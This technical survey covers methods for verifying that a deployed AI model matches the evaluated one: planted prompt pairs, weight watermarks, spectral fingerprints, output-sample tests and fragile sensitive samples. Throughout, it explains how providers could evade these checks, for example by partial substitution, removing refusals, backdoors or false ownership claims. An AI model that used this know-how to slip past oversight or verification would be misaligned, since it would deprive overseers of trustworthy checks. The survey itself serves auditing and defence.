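The overseer also needs someone with access to the weights, usually the developer, to plant the pairs. If the developer also runs the service, it knows every pair, so the check can't catch it cheating. Planted pairs are more useful against a separate company that hosts or resells the model, as long as the developer keeps the pairs secret from that company.

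Training the pairs into a model also changes the model. In one of Russinovich and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 6.2%. An overseer therefore has to add the pairs before evaluating the model. Otherwise, later checks would be looking for a slightly different model from the one evaluated.

### Who chose the questions?

An owner can also cheat by claiming someone else's model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied this with image classifiers. The false accuser prepares slightly altered pictures that cause many independently trained models to make the same mistake, then registers them as a secret set. The accuser can do this and publish a dated commitment before the accused model exists. These claims succeeded against every scheme the researchers tested, including the one by Adi and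 colleagues, and against Amazon's Rekognition image service. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found that existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to false claims.

An overseer faces a similar risk when somebody else supplies the questions. A provider could offer a set that its cheaper model also passes, and a commitment would prove only that the provider hadn't changed the set later. Overseers should therefore choose the questions themselves, or at least try them on several unrelated models first. Chain and Hash makes this cheating harder because the supplier can't choose the responses, and iSeal lets the judge choose the prompt.

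The false-claims study used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may overstate the risk for language models, which can give many more answers. But an unrelated model can pass even by accident, as one did when the TRAP prompt hinted at the secret number.

### Passing after tampering

When Russinovich and colleagues stored their marked models at 8-bit precision, the probability of the secret responses fell by less than 2.5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations and could still confirm ownership within 25 attempts. An overseer using the same check might not notice that the model's medical advice had changed.

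As with ProFLingo's scores, counting the pairs that have stopped working would reveal more than a pass or fail, though removing a model's refusals might again change too little to notice. A tamperer who had the logs could also add the used pairs to the new training data so that they would still work.

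## Watermarks read from the weights

An overseer who can open the model file can check it without relying on the model's answers. The simplest check is to compare the file's hash with the one recorded at the evaluation. A match shows that the overseer has exactly the evaluated file, which no test of outputs can establish. Showing that this file produced the answers would still require something like attestation.

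A mismatch is harder to interpret. The hash changes completely whether someone removes the model's refusals or saves the same weights in another file format. Hashing each layer separately at least shows which layers differ. Overseers who kept a full copy of the intended model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see how much each weight changed, but not how the changes affect the model's behaviour.

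A weight watermark is a pattern that the developer writes into a model's weights with a secret key. The developer can check for it without needing the weights to match the original bit for bit. Like planted question-and-answer pairs, these watermarks are mostly meant for ownership disputes. Xu and colleagues describe one such dispute from 2024, in which the team behind Llama3-V released it without crediting the model they had built it from, then withdrew it after public scrutiny.

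### Writing bits into a layer

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published what they believed was the first watermark of this kind. They used image classifiers, whose layers contain filters, small grids of weights that scan a picture. Their method has four steps:

1. The owner picks a layer and averages its filters into a single list of weights, $w$. Averaging makes the order of the filters irrelevant.
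2. The owner draws a secret matrix $X$, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the watermark.
3. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in its row by the matching weight and adds up the results. A total of zero or more gives a 1, and a negative total gives a 0.
4. To write the bits, the owner adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

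Here $E_0$ measures the model's mistakes on its ordinary task, and $E_R$ measures how far the totals are from producing the chosen bits. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which kept the penalty small.

Suppose the list has only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the owner wants to write the bits 1, 1, 1. The third bit starts out wrong, so training moves the weights to 0.3, 0 and 0.4.

| Row of the secret matrix | Total before | Bit before | Total after | Bit after |
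|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each bit read from an unmarked model is correct half the time, so one unmarked model in eight would match all three. With the 256 bits that Uchida and colleagues used in most of their tests, the chance is $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. These odds assume that the owner drew the matrix without looking at the suspect model. Reversing the signs in a row of the matrix reverses that row's bit, so anyone can construct a matrix that reads any message out of any model. The owner therefore has to commit to the matrix and the message in advance.

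The marked classifier got 7.97% of test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. All 256 bits survived further training, even on a different set of pictures. They also survived pruning that set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, but two bits were wrong when 80% were set to zero.

Writing a second watermark over the first did more damage, corrupting 30.9% of the first one's bits in one layer, 8.6% in a larger layer and 0.4% in the largest. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) calls this a weakness against deliberate overwriting. In the worst case, 177 of the 256 bits were still right, and an unmarked model would match that many by chance only about once in two billion attempts. The owner could still recognise the model, but would need error correction to read a message from it, such as a customer number.

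### Products that survive shuffling

Language models also have identifying patterns in their weights that nobody planted. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, treated all of a model's weights as one long vector and compared its direction with that of other models. On a scale where 100 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, ten models that others had made by training LLaMA-7B further scored above 99.5 against the original. Four models with separate origins scored below 2. When the researchers forced the direction to change during fine-tuning, the model deteriorated until it was guessing at random.

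A thief can change the direction without any training, though. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the thief can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. The file looks quite different, but the model gives the same answers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) treats this as a particularly important attack because it takes so little effort.

A thief can also change two matrices in ways that cancel out. If two weights of 6 and 2 only ever act through their product, 12, replacing them with 3 and 4 changes both numbers and has no effect on the model. HuRef therefore compares products of matrices, such as

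$$M_a = \hat{X} W_Q W_K^{T} \hat{X}^{T}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others. $\hat{X}$ holds the numbers that represent a set of rare tokens. Later training tends to change these numbers least. If the thief replaces $W_Q$ with $W_Q C$ and $W_K^T$ with $C^{-1}W_K^T$, the changes cancel and the product stays the same. Shuffling cancels in the same way. Two similar products cover the layer's other main matrices.

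By this measure, 13 descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 82.56 and 99.97 when compared with it, while pairs drawn from 28 independently trained models averaged 0.38. In another test, HuRef identified the correct base model for all 51 fine-tuned models. Its experiments all used only the last two layers, so a change confined to earlier layers would not affect the score.

Publishing these products could leak details of a private model, so HuRef converts them into a picture of a dog, with similar pictures for related models. The company commits to its weights and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the picture came from them. In a presentation of the work, Zeng and colleagues point out that without these steps, a company could publish the fingerprint of one model and serve another.

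Developers can also plant a watermark in quantities that survive shuffling, as *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes.

### Eight numbers for a whole model

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, and they don't change when someone reorders its rows or columns. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use them to build a very compact fingerprint. They take one matrix from each layer and calculate how evenly it spreads its stretching:

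$$f = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar{\sigma}_i \log \bar{\sigma}_i\right)$$

where $\bar{\sigma}_i$ is each singular value's share of the total. Two equal values give 2, but if one of them has 90% of the total, the result is about 1.4. The method averages these results within eight groups of layers, which reduces a model with billions of weights to eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists.

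| Models compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a copy with half its weights pruned | 1.0000 |
| Two different fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version | 0.9727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an 8-bit copy | 0.9108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated Baichuan2-7B | 0.2288 |

Across 29 pairs, every related pair scored at least 0.9108 and every unrelated pair scored at most 0.2288, so the method separates families well. However, the score is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The 8-bit copy probably behaves much like the original, yet it scored lower than a version retrained for programming.

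Other spectral methods show the same stability. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was trained further from Llama-3.1, had nearly identical spectra, while Llama-2's was clearly different. *SELF* (2025) could still identify the original model after applying both disguises that HuRef was designed for, shuffling and matrix changes that cancel out. Wang, Ma and colleagues developed their spectral method, described in *Ghost in the Transformer*, to catch developers who falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch.

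### A secret attached to known facts

A pattern that nobody planted can identify a model's family but can't distinguish copies that a developer has marked differently. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes a secret string of bits into the way a model processes facts it already knows.

The developer chooses one fact for each bit, such as Paris being the capital of France, and draws two secret directions for it, one for 0 and one for 1. A small edit to the weights moves the model's internal state at the word "Paris" towards the direction for the chosen bit, while preserving the answer "France". To read the watermark, the developer runs the model on each fact and checks which direction its internal state is closer to. Anyone who alters the model will presumably want to keep its knowledge of Paris, and so will probably preserve the bit too.

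Dai and colleagues require all 64 bits of a watermark to match before an owner claims a model. An unmarked model would match all 64 by chance with a probability of $2^{-64}$. Accepting up to two wrong bits would raise that probability to only about one in nine quadrillion, so the owner could tolerate some errors.

The researchers tested SEAL on six models against fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation, merging with another model, and distillation, which trains the marked model to imitate another. When they could inspect the model's internal states, the average share of wrong bits never exceeded 0.95%. But by default the attacks altered only layers 5 to 10, and a thief might choose others. The 64-bit watermark shifted scores on 15 standard tests by an average of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

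### Can anyone prove that a watermark is hard to remove?

A watermark that survives a list of attacks may still fail against a better attack. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a limit to how easily anyone could remove their watermark.

Their watermark is in the biases of the model's last layer, fixed numbers that the layer adds to each token's logit. The developer adds a small random number $\Delta_t$ to the bias of each token $t$ and keeps the list of these numbers as the key. To check a suspect file, the developer calculates

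$$S = \sum_t \Delta_t (c_t - w^*_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the bias in the file and $w^*_t$ is the original bias. The total is large if the file contains the watermark and close to zero if the file's biases have nothing to do with the key.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which way to move the biases, and with tens of thousands of tokens, a random move hardly ever leads back towards the original. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, adding the watermark moves the biases by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, but removing it without the key means moving them by a distance proportional to at least $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. With 50,000 tokens, the second distance is about 60 times the first, leaving aside constant factors, and a change that large would ruin the model's text.

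The proof assumes the attacker has no better guess at the original biases than the marked ones. Many models have no biases in the last layer, and an attacker who knows the original had none can delete the marked biases. Christ and colleagues also prove that the developer can detect the watermark in the model's text, but only if the attacker changes nothing except the biases.

The experiments tested watermark detection on texts of about 300 tokens from OPT-6.7B, an open model. At the stronger settings, detection stayed above 80% after random noise as large as the watermark was added. With twice as much noise at one strong setting, the quality score fell to zero, but detection was still at least 50%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker at this scale. For a watermark of strength 0.3, it becomes meaningful only once a text has about 125 different tokens, and most of the test texts had fewer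 than 100.

Quantisation barely affects this kind of watermark. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested a scheme it calls "Unremovable", apparently the one by Christ and colleagues. The detection rate was 99.4% before quantisation to 8 bits and 99.3% after.

### The right ancestor but the wrong model

Watermarks that survive a thief's changes to the weights tend to survive a tamperer's too, as planted question-and-answer pairs do. Someone who fine-tunes the intended model to recommend one company's products doesn't have to forge or remove a watermark. The altered file no longer matches the recorded hash, but its watermark still shows that it derives from the intended model.

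HuRef gave Alpaca and Beaver, both descendants of LLaMA-7B, a score of 99.97 against each other, and gave Alpaca 99.95 against LLaMA-7B. An overseer who had evaluated Alpaca and received Beaver would therefore see an almost perfect match. An unaltered file would score exactly 100, so any lower score is evidence of a change, but the hash would already have revealed the change.

A mark is more useful when a provider offers an innocent explanation for a failed hash, such as that it only quantised the intended model. The mark can then confirm that the file descends from that model, which is strong evidence that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper model from another family. It can't confirm that quantisation was the only change.

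### A model with two parents

Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. A provider could merge the intended model with a sibling trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Nine of the 13 LLaMA-7B descendants in HuRef's comparison scored above 98.8 against one another, so merging two such siblings would probably produce a model that matches both of them and their common base. Overseers could not tell from the score that the provider had mixed in a model they had never evaluated.

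Merging parents from different families would give a less clear result. If their weights were unrelated and similar in size, a half-and-half merger would score roughly 25 against each parent. Each HuRef product multiplies four averaged matrices, giving sixteen terms, only one of which comes entirely from a given parent. A score of 25 is far above the scores of unrelated models and far below those of any descendant in the study, so whether the merger counted as a descendant would depend on the overseer's threshold. Such mergers are probably rare, since averaging unrelated models usually produces a useless model.

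Liu and colleagues describe weight-based fingerprints as typically weak after merging unless the method specifically accounts for it. SEAL's low error rate doesn't settle whether such fingerprints survive merging, because Dai and colleagues merged the marked model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, in a ratio of 70 to 30, so both models had started with the same watermark.

Uchida's watermark can survive a merger with an unmarked model of the same design. Each bit's total is a sum over the model's weights, so averaging two models' weights also averages their totals. If a bit's total is 2 in the marked parent and −0.5 in the other, the merged model's total is 0.75, and the bit still reads as 1. If the other parent has its own watermark under a different matrix, averaging tends to preserve that one too. Two developers could then each show that the file descends from their model, even if neither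 had evaluated the merged version.

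## Comparing samples of output with a reference model

Overseers who can't open the model file can still compare answers from the served system with answers from a reference model. With hundreds of answers from each, they can test whether both sets plausibly came from the same source, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

Write $P(y|x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $Q(y|x)$ for the same probability in the served system. The starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, is that

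$$P(y|x) = Q(y|x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The test rejects this hypothesis if the two samples differ more than chance would explain. The overseers choose the false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and want the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference, to be as high as possible.

A language model can give an enormous number of different answers. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two samples of a few hundred 50-token answers may have no answer in common, even if the same model wrote both. The overseers would learn almost nothing from counting how often each complete answer appears, so they need a way to measure how similar two different answers are.

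### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a very simple measure of similarity. Their test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses prompts that resemble the intended use. In most of the experiments, these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, with the same temperature and maximum length.
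3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the Hamming kernel, $k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$.
4. The auditor combines the counts into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

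5. The auditor shuffles all the answers, splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates the MMD, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. The test rejects if this share is below 5%.

In the formula, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference model, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the served system, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs.

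Suppose an auditor asks the reference model and the served system three times each to name an animal, and compares the answers letter by letter. The reference model answers "cat", "cat" and "bat", and the served system answers "dog", "dog" and "dot". The pairs within the reference sample match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The served sample has the same average. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each sample, only the three that include "dot" match, each in the final letter, so the average is 0.33. The MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.33, or 4.

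If the auditor swaps "bat" and "dot", the MMD drops to 0.67. There are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two labelled groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give an MMD of 4. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. Even though the two sides gave completely different answers, three from each are too few to reject at the 5% level. With four from each side, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/70, or about 3%.

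The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss some differences between models. If one model answers "aa" or "bb" and another answers "ab" or "ba", with equal probability in each case, both have the same letter frequencies in each position. Their MMD is zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues tried kernels without this weakness, but those needed far more answers to detect the usual changes.

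### What the test detects

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark in their text. Its power against quantisation varied a great deal from one model to another:

| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
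| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

These figures come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only text, so an auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. For the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79% to 30%, and raising it to 96% took 50 answers per prompt.

Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always detected a swap, except for some swaps within the Llama family. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia.

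In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers serving four Llama models. They counted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as faithful and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

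Some of the differences were large. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. On a set of programming problems, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6%, compared with 67% for the published weights. But the test can't determine whether Perplexity was running a different model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which could also happen if the service ignored the requested temperature.

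### When only some answers come from the substitute

The test loses power quickly if a provider mixes genuine and substituted answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers comes from another model $A$, the formula for the MMD gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\ (1-\rho)P + \rho A\big) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P, A)$$

When a provider substitutes 20% of its answers, the discrepancy is only 4% of what it would be if it substituted all of them, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many answers. At 10%, the discrepancy falls to 1%, and detection takes roughly 100 times as many.

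Cai and colleagues measured this loss on two Llama models with 70 billion weights, replacing some of the answers with answers from 8-bit copies. The test detected complete substitution well, but when only 20% of the answers were replaced, its power was about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate with an honest provider.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from each request. The test sends 100 prompts from real users to the API once each, and collects 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the reference model. It scores every answer by how high its tokens rank when the reference model's possible tokens are ordered by probability, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the API's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the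 ranking. Too many near one end, or in the middle, indicate a difference.

The rank test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B 39% of the time, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%, compared with 21% for the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The rank test also has an advantage against a provider that filters requests, because it uses ordinary prompts and never repeats one.

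### Classifiers, benchmarks and exact matches

Cai and colleagues also tried several other comparisons for detecting quantisation. In one, they trained style classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers told quantised copies from the originals with an accuracy of 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier reportedly reaches about 98% when the models are unrelated.

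Benchmark scores hardly changed either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. A provider can also keep its temperature setting secret, then blame a high temperature for a disappointing score.

An auditor can't rely on exact matches, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various APIs and to local copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, the outputs never matched exactly.

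*BlockLock* (2026) traces one such mismatch to its source. The same model answered the same prompt several times on the same kind of chip, with no other requests in the batch. At the 280th token, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625. This put a different token in first place, and the text diverged from there. Restricting which low-level routines the chip could use removed the variation.

### How honest providers differ

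Small numerical errors are only one reason honest providers' answers differ. Many providers restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Some penalise words that have already appeared, or add a default system prompt. Providers rarely document these settings, and each one changes the distribution of answers without changing the model.

Sensitive tests also detect differences in temperature and text formatting. Gao and colleagues' test distinguished a temperature of 0.5 from a temperature of 1 every time. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in every trial because the API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

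*AgentProv* (2026) finds that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substituting models. It proposes comparing which tools a model calls in a given situation, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect this. Serving software also matters. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates its effect by running the same five open models under five serving programs and comparing them with a standard implementation.

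*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how harmless changes to a model's settings affect a test of its identity. The test asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters or colours, and compares how often each option comes up. With five questions asked 50 times each, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models studied closely, and each audit cost no more than five cents. The researchers then changed the settings but kept the model the same. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case, or made another change of similar size, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt.

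### Testing against a family of honest settings

An honest provider may use any of many settings, so a fair test has to check whether any acceptable combination could have produced the answers. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used a small one when they accepted two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October, uses a much larger one.

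API-TAIL adjusts for any shift across the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that remain anomalous. It does this because a higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat less probable under the reference model, whereas sending one request in ten to a cheaper model changes only those answers. They may contain tokens that the intended model would almost never choose.

The auditor gives each answer a score:

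$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference model at temperature $T$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal when the reference model chooses that token itself. If the answer is a single word, and the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 99% and "no" 1%, then "yes" scores about −0.1 and "no" scores about 10.

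The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and scores the answers at many possible temperatures.
2. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores add up to as near zero as possible. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. The auditor compares this count with a threshold. To set it, they run the reference model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, and find a count for each that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time. The largest of these counts is the threshold.

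In the experiments, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 anomalous answers out of 200. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was below 1% at 23 of them, and the highest was 6.9%. They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of the answers with a substitute model's, using 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. The median detection rate was 99%, and the rate was at least 69% for 13 of the combinations. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, while ordinary answers had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

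| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the figures in the fourth row to 62% and 93%. The last row stayed at 0%, and even at a substitution rate of 25% the test caught that substitute at most 7% of the time. A provider that quietly kept using an old release for some requests could well go undetected.

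The older MMD and rank tests did far worse under the same conditions. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings, neither test detected the main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate. The researchers had adapted both tests themselves and gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt. However, a separate run on the Qwen model with ten answers per prompt also detected nothing at substitution rates of up to 25%.

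### Who decides which settings are honest?

The results of a composite test depend on the list of honest settings. When that list left out penalties for repeated words, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. A provider that uses an unusual but legitimate setting missing from the list could also be flagged.

A list can also be too broad. API-TAIL's list includes copies with weights stored in 4 bits, and endpoints that served 4-bit models passed at least 98.7% of the time on short answers. That may be reasonable for a customer who only wants the advertised model, but overseers who evaluated the full-precision version would have to remove such copies from the list. The test might still miss them, because it looks for a few very anomalous answers and quantisation tends to change every answer slightly. It might miss light fine-tuning for the same reason.

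### What a rejection leaves open

If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects, the overseers have evidence that the served system's answers differ from the reference model's under the settings they allowed for, but they still don't know why. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. That provider says it adds its own system prompt, which would be enough to explain the result even if the weights were right.

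Zhang and colleagues used both Model Equality Testing and LLMmap in their audit of resold models. They treat a rejection by Model Equality Testing only as evidence that the answers differ, and reserve the term "deceptive model claim" for endpoints whose fingerprint matched a specific different model. On endpoints they had set up themselves, Model Equality Testing raised false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

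A pass on one kind of prompt may also not hold for another. The three resold Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints whose accuracy on medical questions had collapsed all passed when the test used prompts from a mathematics competition, but two of them failed on harder science questions. Overseers who care about medical advice therefore need to include medical prompts in the test.

Besides detecting a mismatch, Miao and colleagues try to estimate which model is responsible and what share of requests it handles. They record the answers of several candidate substitutes and calculate which mixture with the intended model best explains the observed frequencies. If the intended model chooses "red" 60% of the time and a candidate chooses it 20% of the time, a system that chooses it 50% of the time is consistent with the candidate handling 25% of requests. In simulations with 250 requests, the typical error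 in the estimated share was at most about 6 percentage points. But the method assumes that the provider mixed in one of the candidates at a constant rate. If a new system prompt produced the same frequencies, the method would wrongly estimate that a candidate was handling some of the requests.

### Where the reference answers come from

Anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy of a model with published weights, but getting that much computing power can be a serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues couldn't run Llama 3.1 405B, so they could only compare its providers with one another.

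Only the developer of a closed model, and anyone it trusts with a copy, has the weights. Most outsiders therefore can't use API-TAIL or the rank test, because both need the reference model's probabilities for every token. The MMD test and Miao and colleagues' test need only text, so an auditor can use the developer's official API as the reference. This works for checking resellers, as Zhang and colleagues did, but it can't reveal a substitution by the developer, because the same substitute would also supply the reference answers.

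Overseers can check the developer itself by saving a large sample of answers on the day of the evaluation and comparing later answers with it. Gao and colleagues suggest this method for detecting change over time. But a dishonest developer could recognise the repeated prompts. Overseers also have to trust that the intended model produced the original sample. If a cheaper model was already answering some requests that day, its answers are part of the reference, and later samples with the same mixture will pass.

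Large samples are also expensive to collect continuously, so some researchers look for inputs that reveal a change to the model with far fewer tokens. Cai and colleagues conclude that no test of output text is reliable against a determined provider, and recommend trusted hardware instead.

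## Challenges chosen to fail when the weights change

When overseers compare large samples of output, most of the prompts they send have answers that would hardly change if someone altered the model slightly. They need far fewer requests if they send only the prompts whose answers are most likely to change when the weights change slightly. Such a prompt works as a fragile mark, which is a fingerprint or watermark designed to break when the model changes.

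A watermark that proves ownership has to survive fine-tuning, so it can't show an overseer that the model was fine-tuned. Researchers therefore judge robust watermarks by the heaviest modification they survive and fragile watermarks by the slightest one that breaks them. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, date the first robust watermarks for models to 2017 and the first fragile ones to 2019, and count nearly 20 significant works on fragile watermarks.

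Some fragile watermarks are embedded in the weights. One method hides a hash of the model in the parameters that least affect its performance. Others divide the weights into blocks so that a check can identify which block has changed. An overseer who can read the weights could already detect any change with an ordinary hash, so these watermarks mainly help locate the damage and sometimes repair it. Fragile watermarks are much more useful to an overseer who sees only the model's answers.

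### Sensitive samples

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads a face-recognition model to a cloud company and keeps a copy. Someone then alters the uploaded model so that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same person. The customer doesn't know about the glasses, and ordinary test photographs don't reveal the change because the model still recognises everyone else correctly.

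But planting this backdoor moves the weights. He and colleagues therefore look for the inputs whose outputs respond most strongly to any movement of the weights, which they call sensitive samples:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2$$

Here $f(W,x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ with weights $W$. The fraction measures how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, and the double bars with the exponent add up the squares of these effects. For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w$ times $x$, raising $w$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 when $x = 1$ and by 0.1 when $x = 10$, so 10 is the better test input.

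The customer starts from a normal photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise this quantity, stopping before the picture looks strange. One picture may not be enough, because if a neuron outputs zero for that picture, changes to the weights leading out of it don't affect the answer. The customer therefore picks a set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten pictures activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

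| Change to the model | Sensitive samples sent | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 2 | 99.8% |
| Traffic-sign classifier retrained to misread stop signs | 2 | 99.97% |
| Image classifier stored in 8 bits instead of 32 | 1 | 50.3% |
| The same 8-bit classifier | 6 | 99.5% |

In these tests the customer saw only the model's top label. Two ordinary pictures would have exposed the altered traffic-sign classifier 10.6% of the time. In every experiment, fewer than ten sensitive samples detected over 99% of the attacks, and the customer didn't need to know the trigger. There were no false alarms, because these classifiers always give the same answer to the same picture.

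Later researchers placed their samples near a classifier's decision boundary, where two labels score almost equally and a slight change is enough to switch the model's answer. According to *SDBF*, which presents a method for models that return only a label, boundary samples detect tampering clearly better than samples chosen only by the size of the derivative.

### Five prompts for a language model

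A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and it has so many weights that maximising the formula above takes a lot of computing. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It shows that, under some assumptions about the network, a prompt's sensitivity rises with the size of the numbers entering the model's last layer. Searching for prompts that make those numbers large is much easier than maximising the formula, and it reduced the time needed to make a prompt by about 70%.

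To allow for randomness, the check uses a list of the intact model's 50 most probable first tokens for each prompt. If the served model starts its reply with a token outside the list, the check flags the model as altered.

Bai and colleagues tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which they fine-tuned, quantised or backdoored. In the hardest case, a single prompt detected only 43.4% of the altered models. Five prompts, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, detected at least 99.2% in every case.

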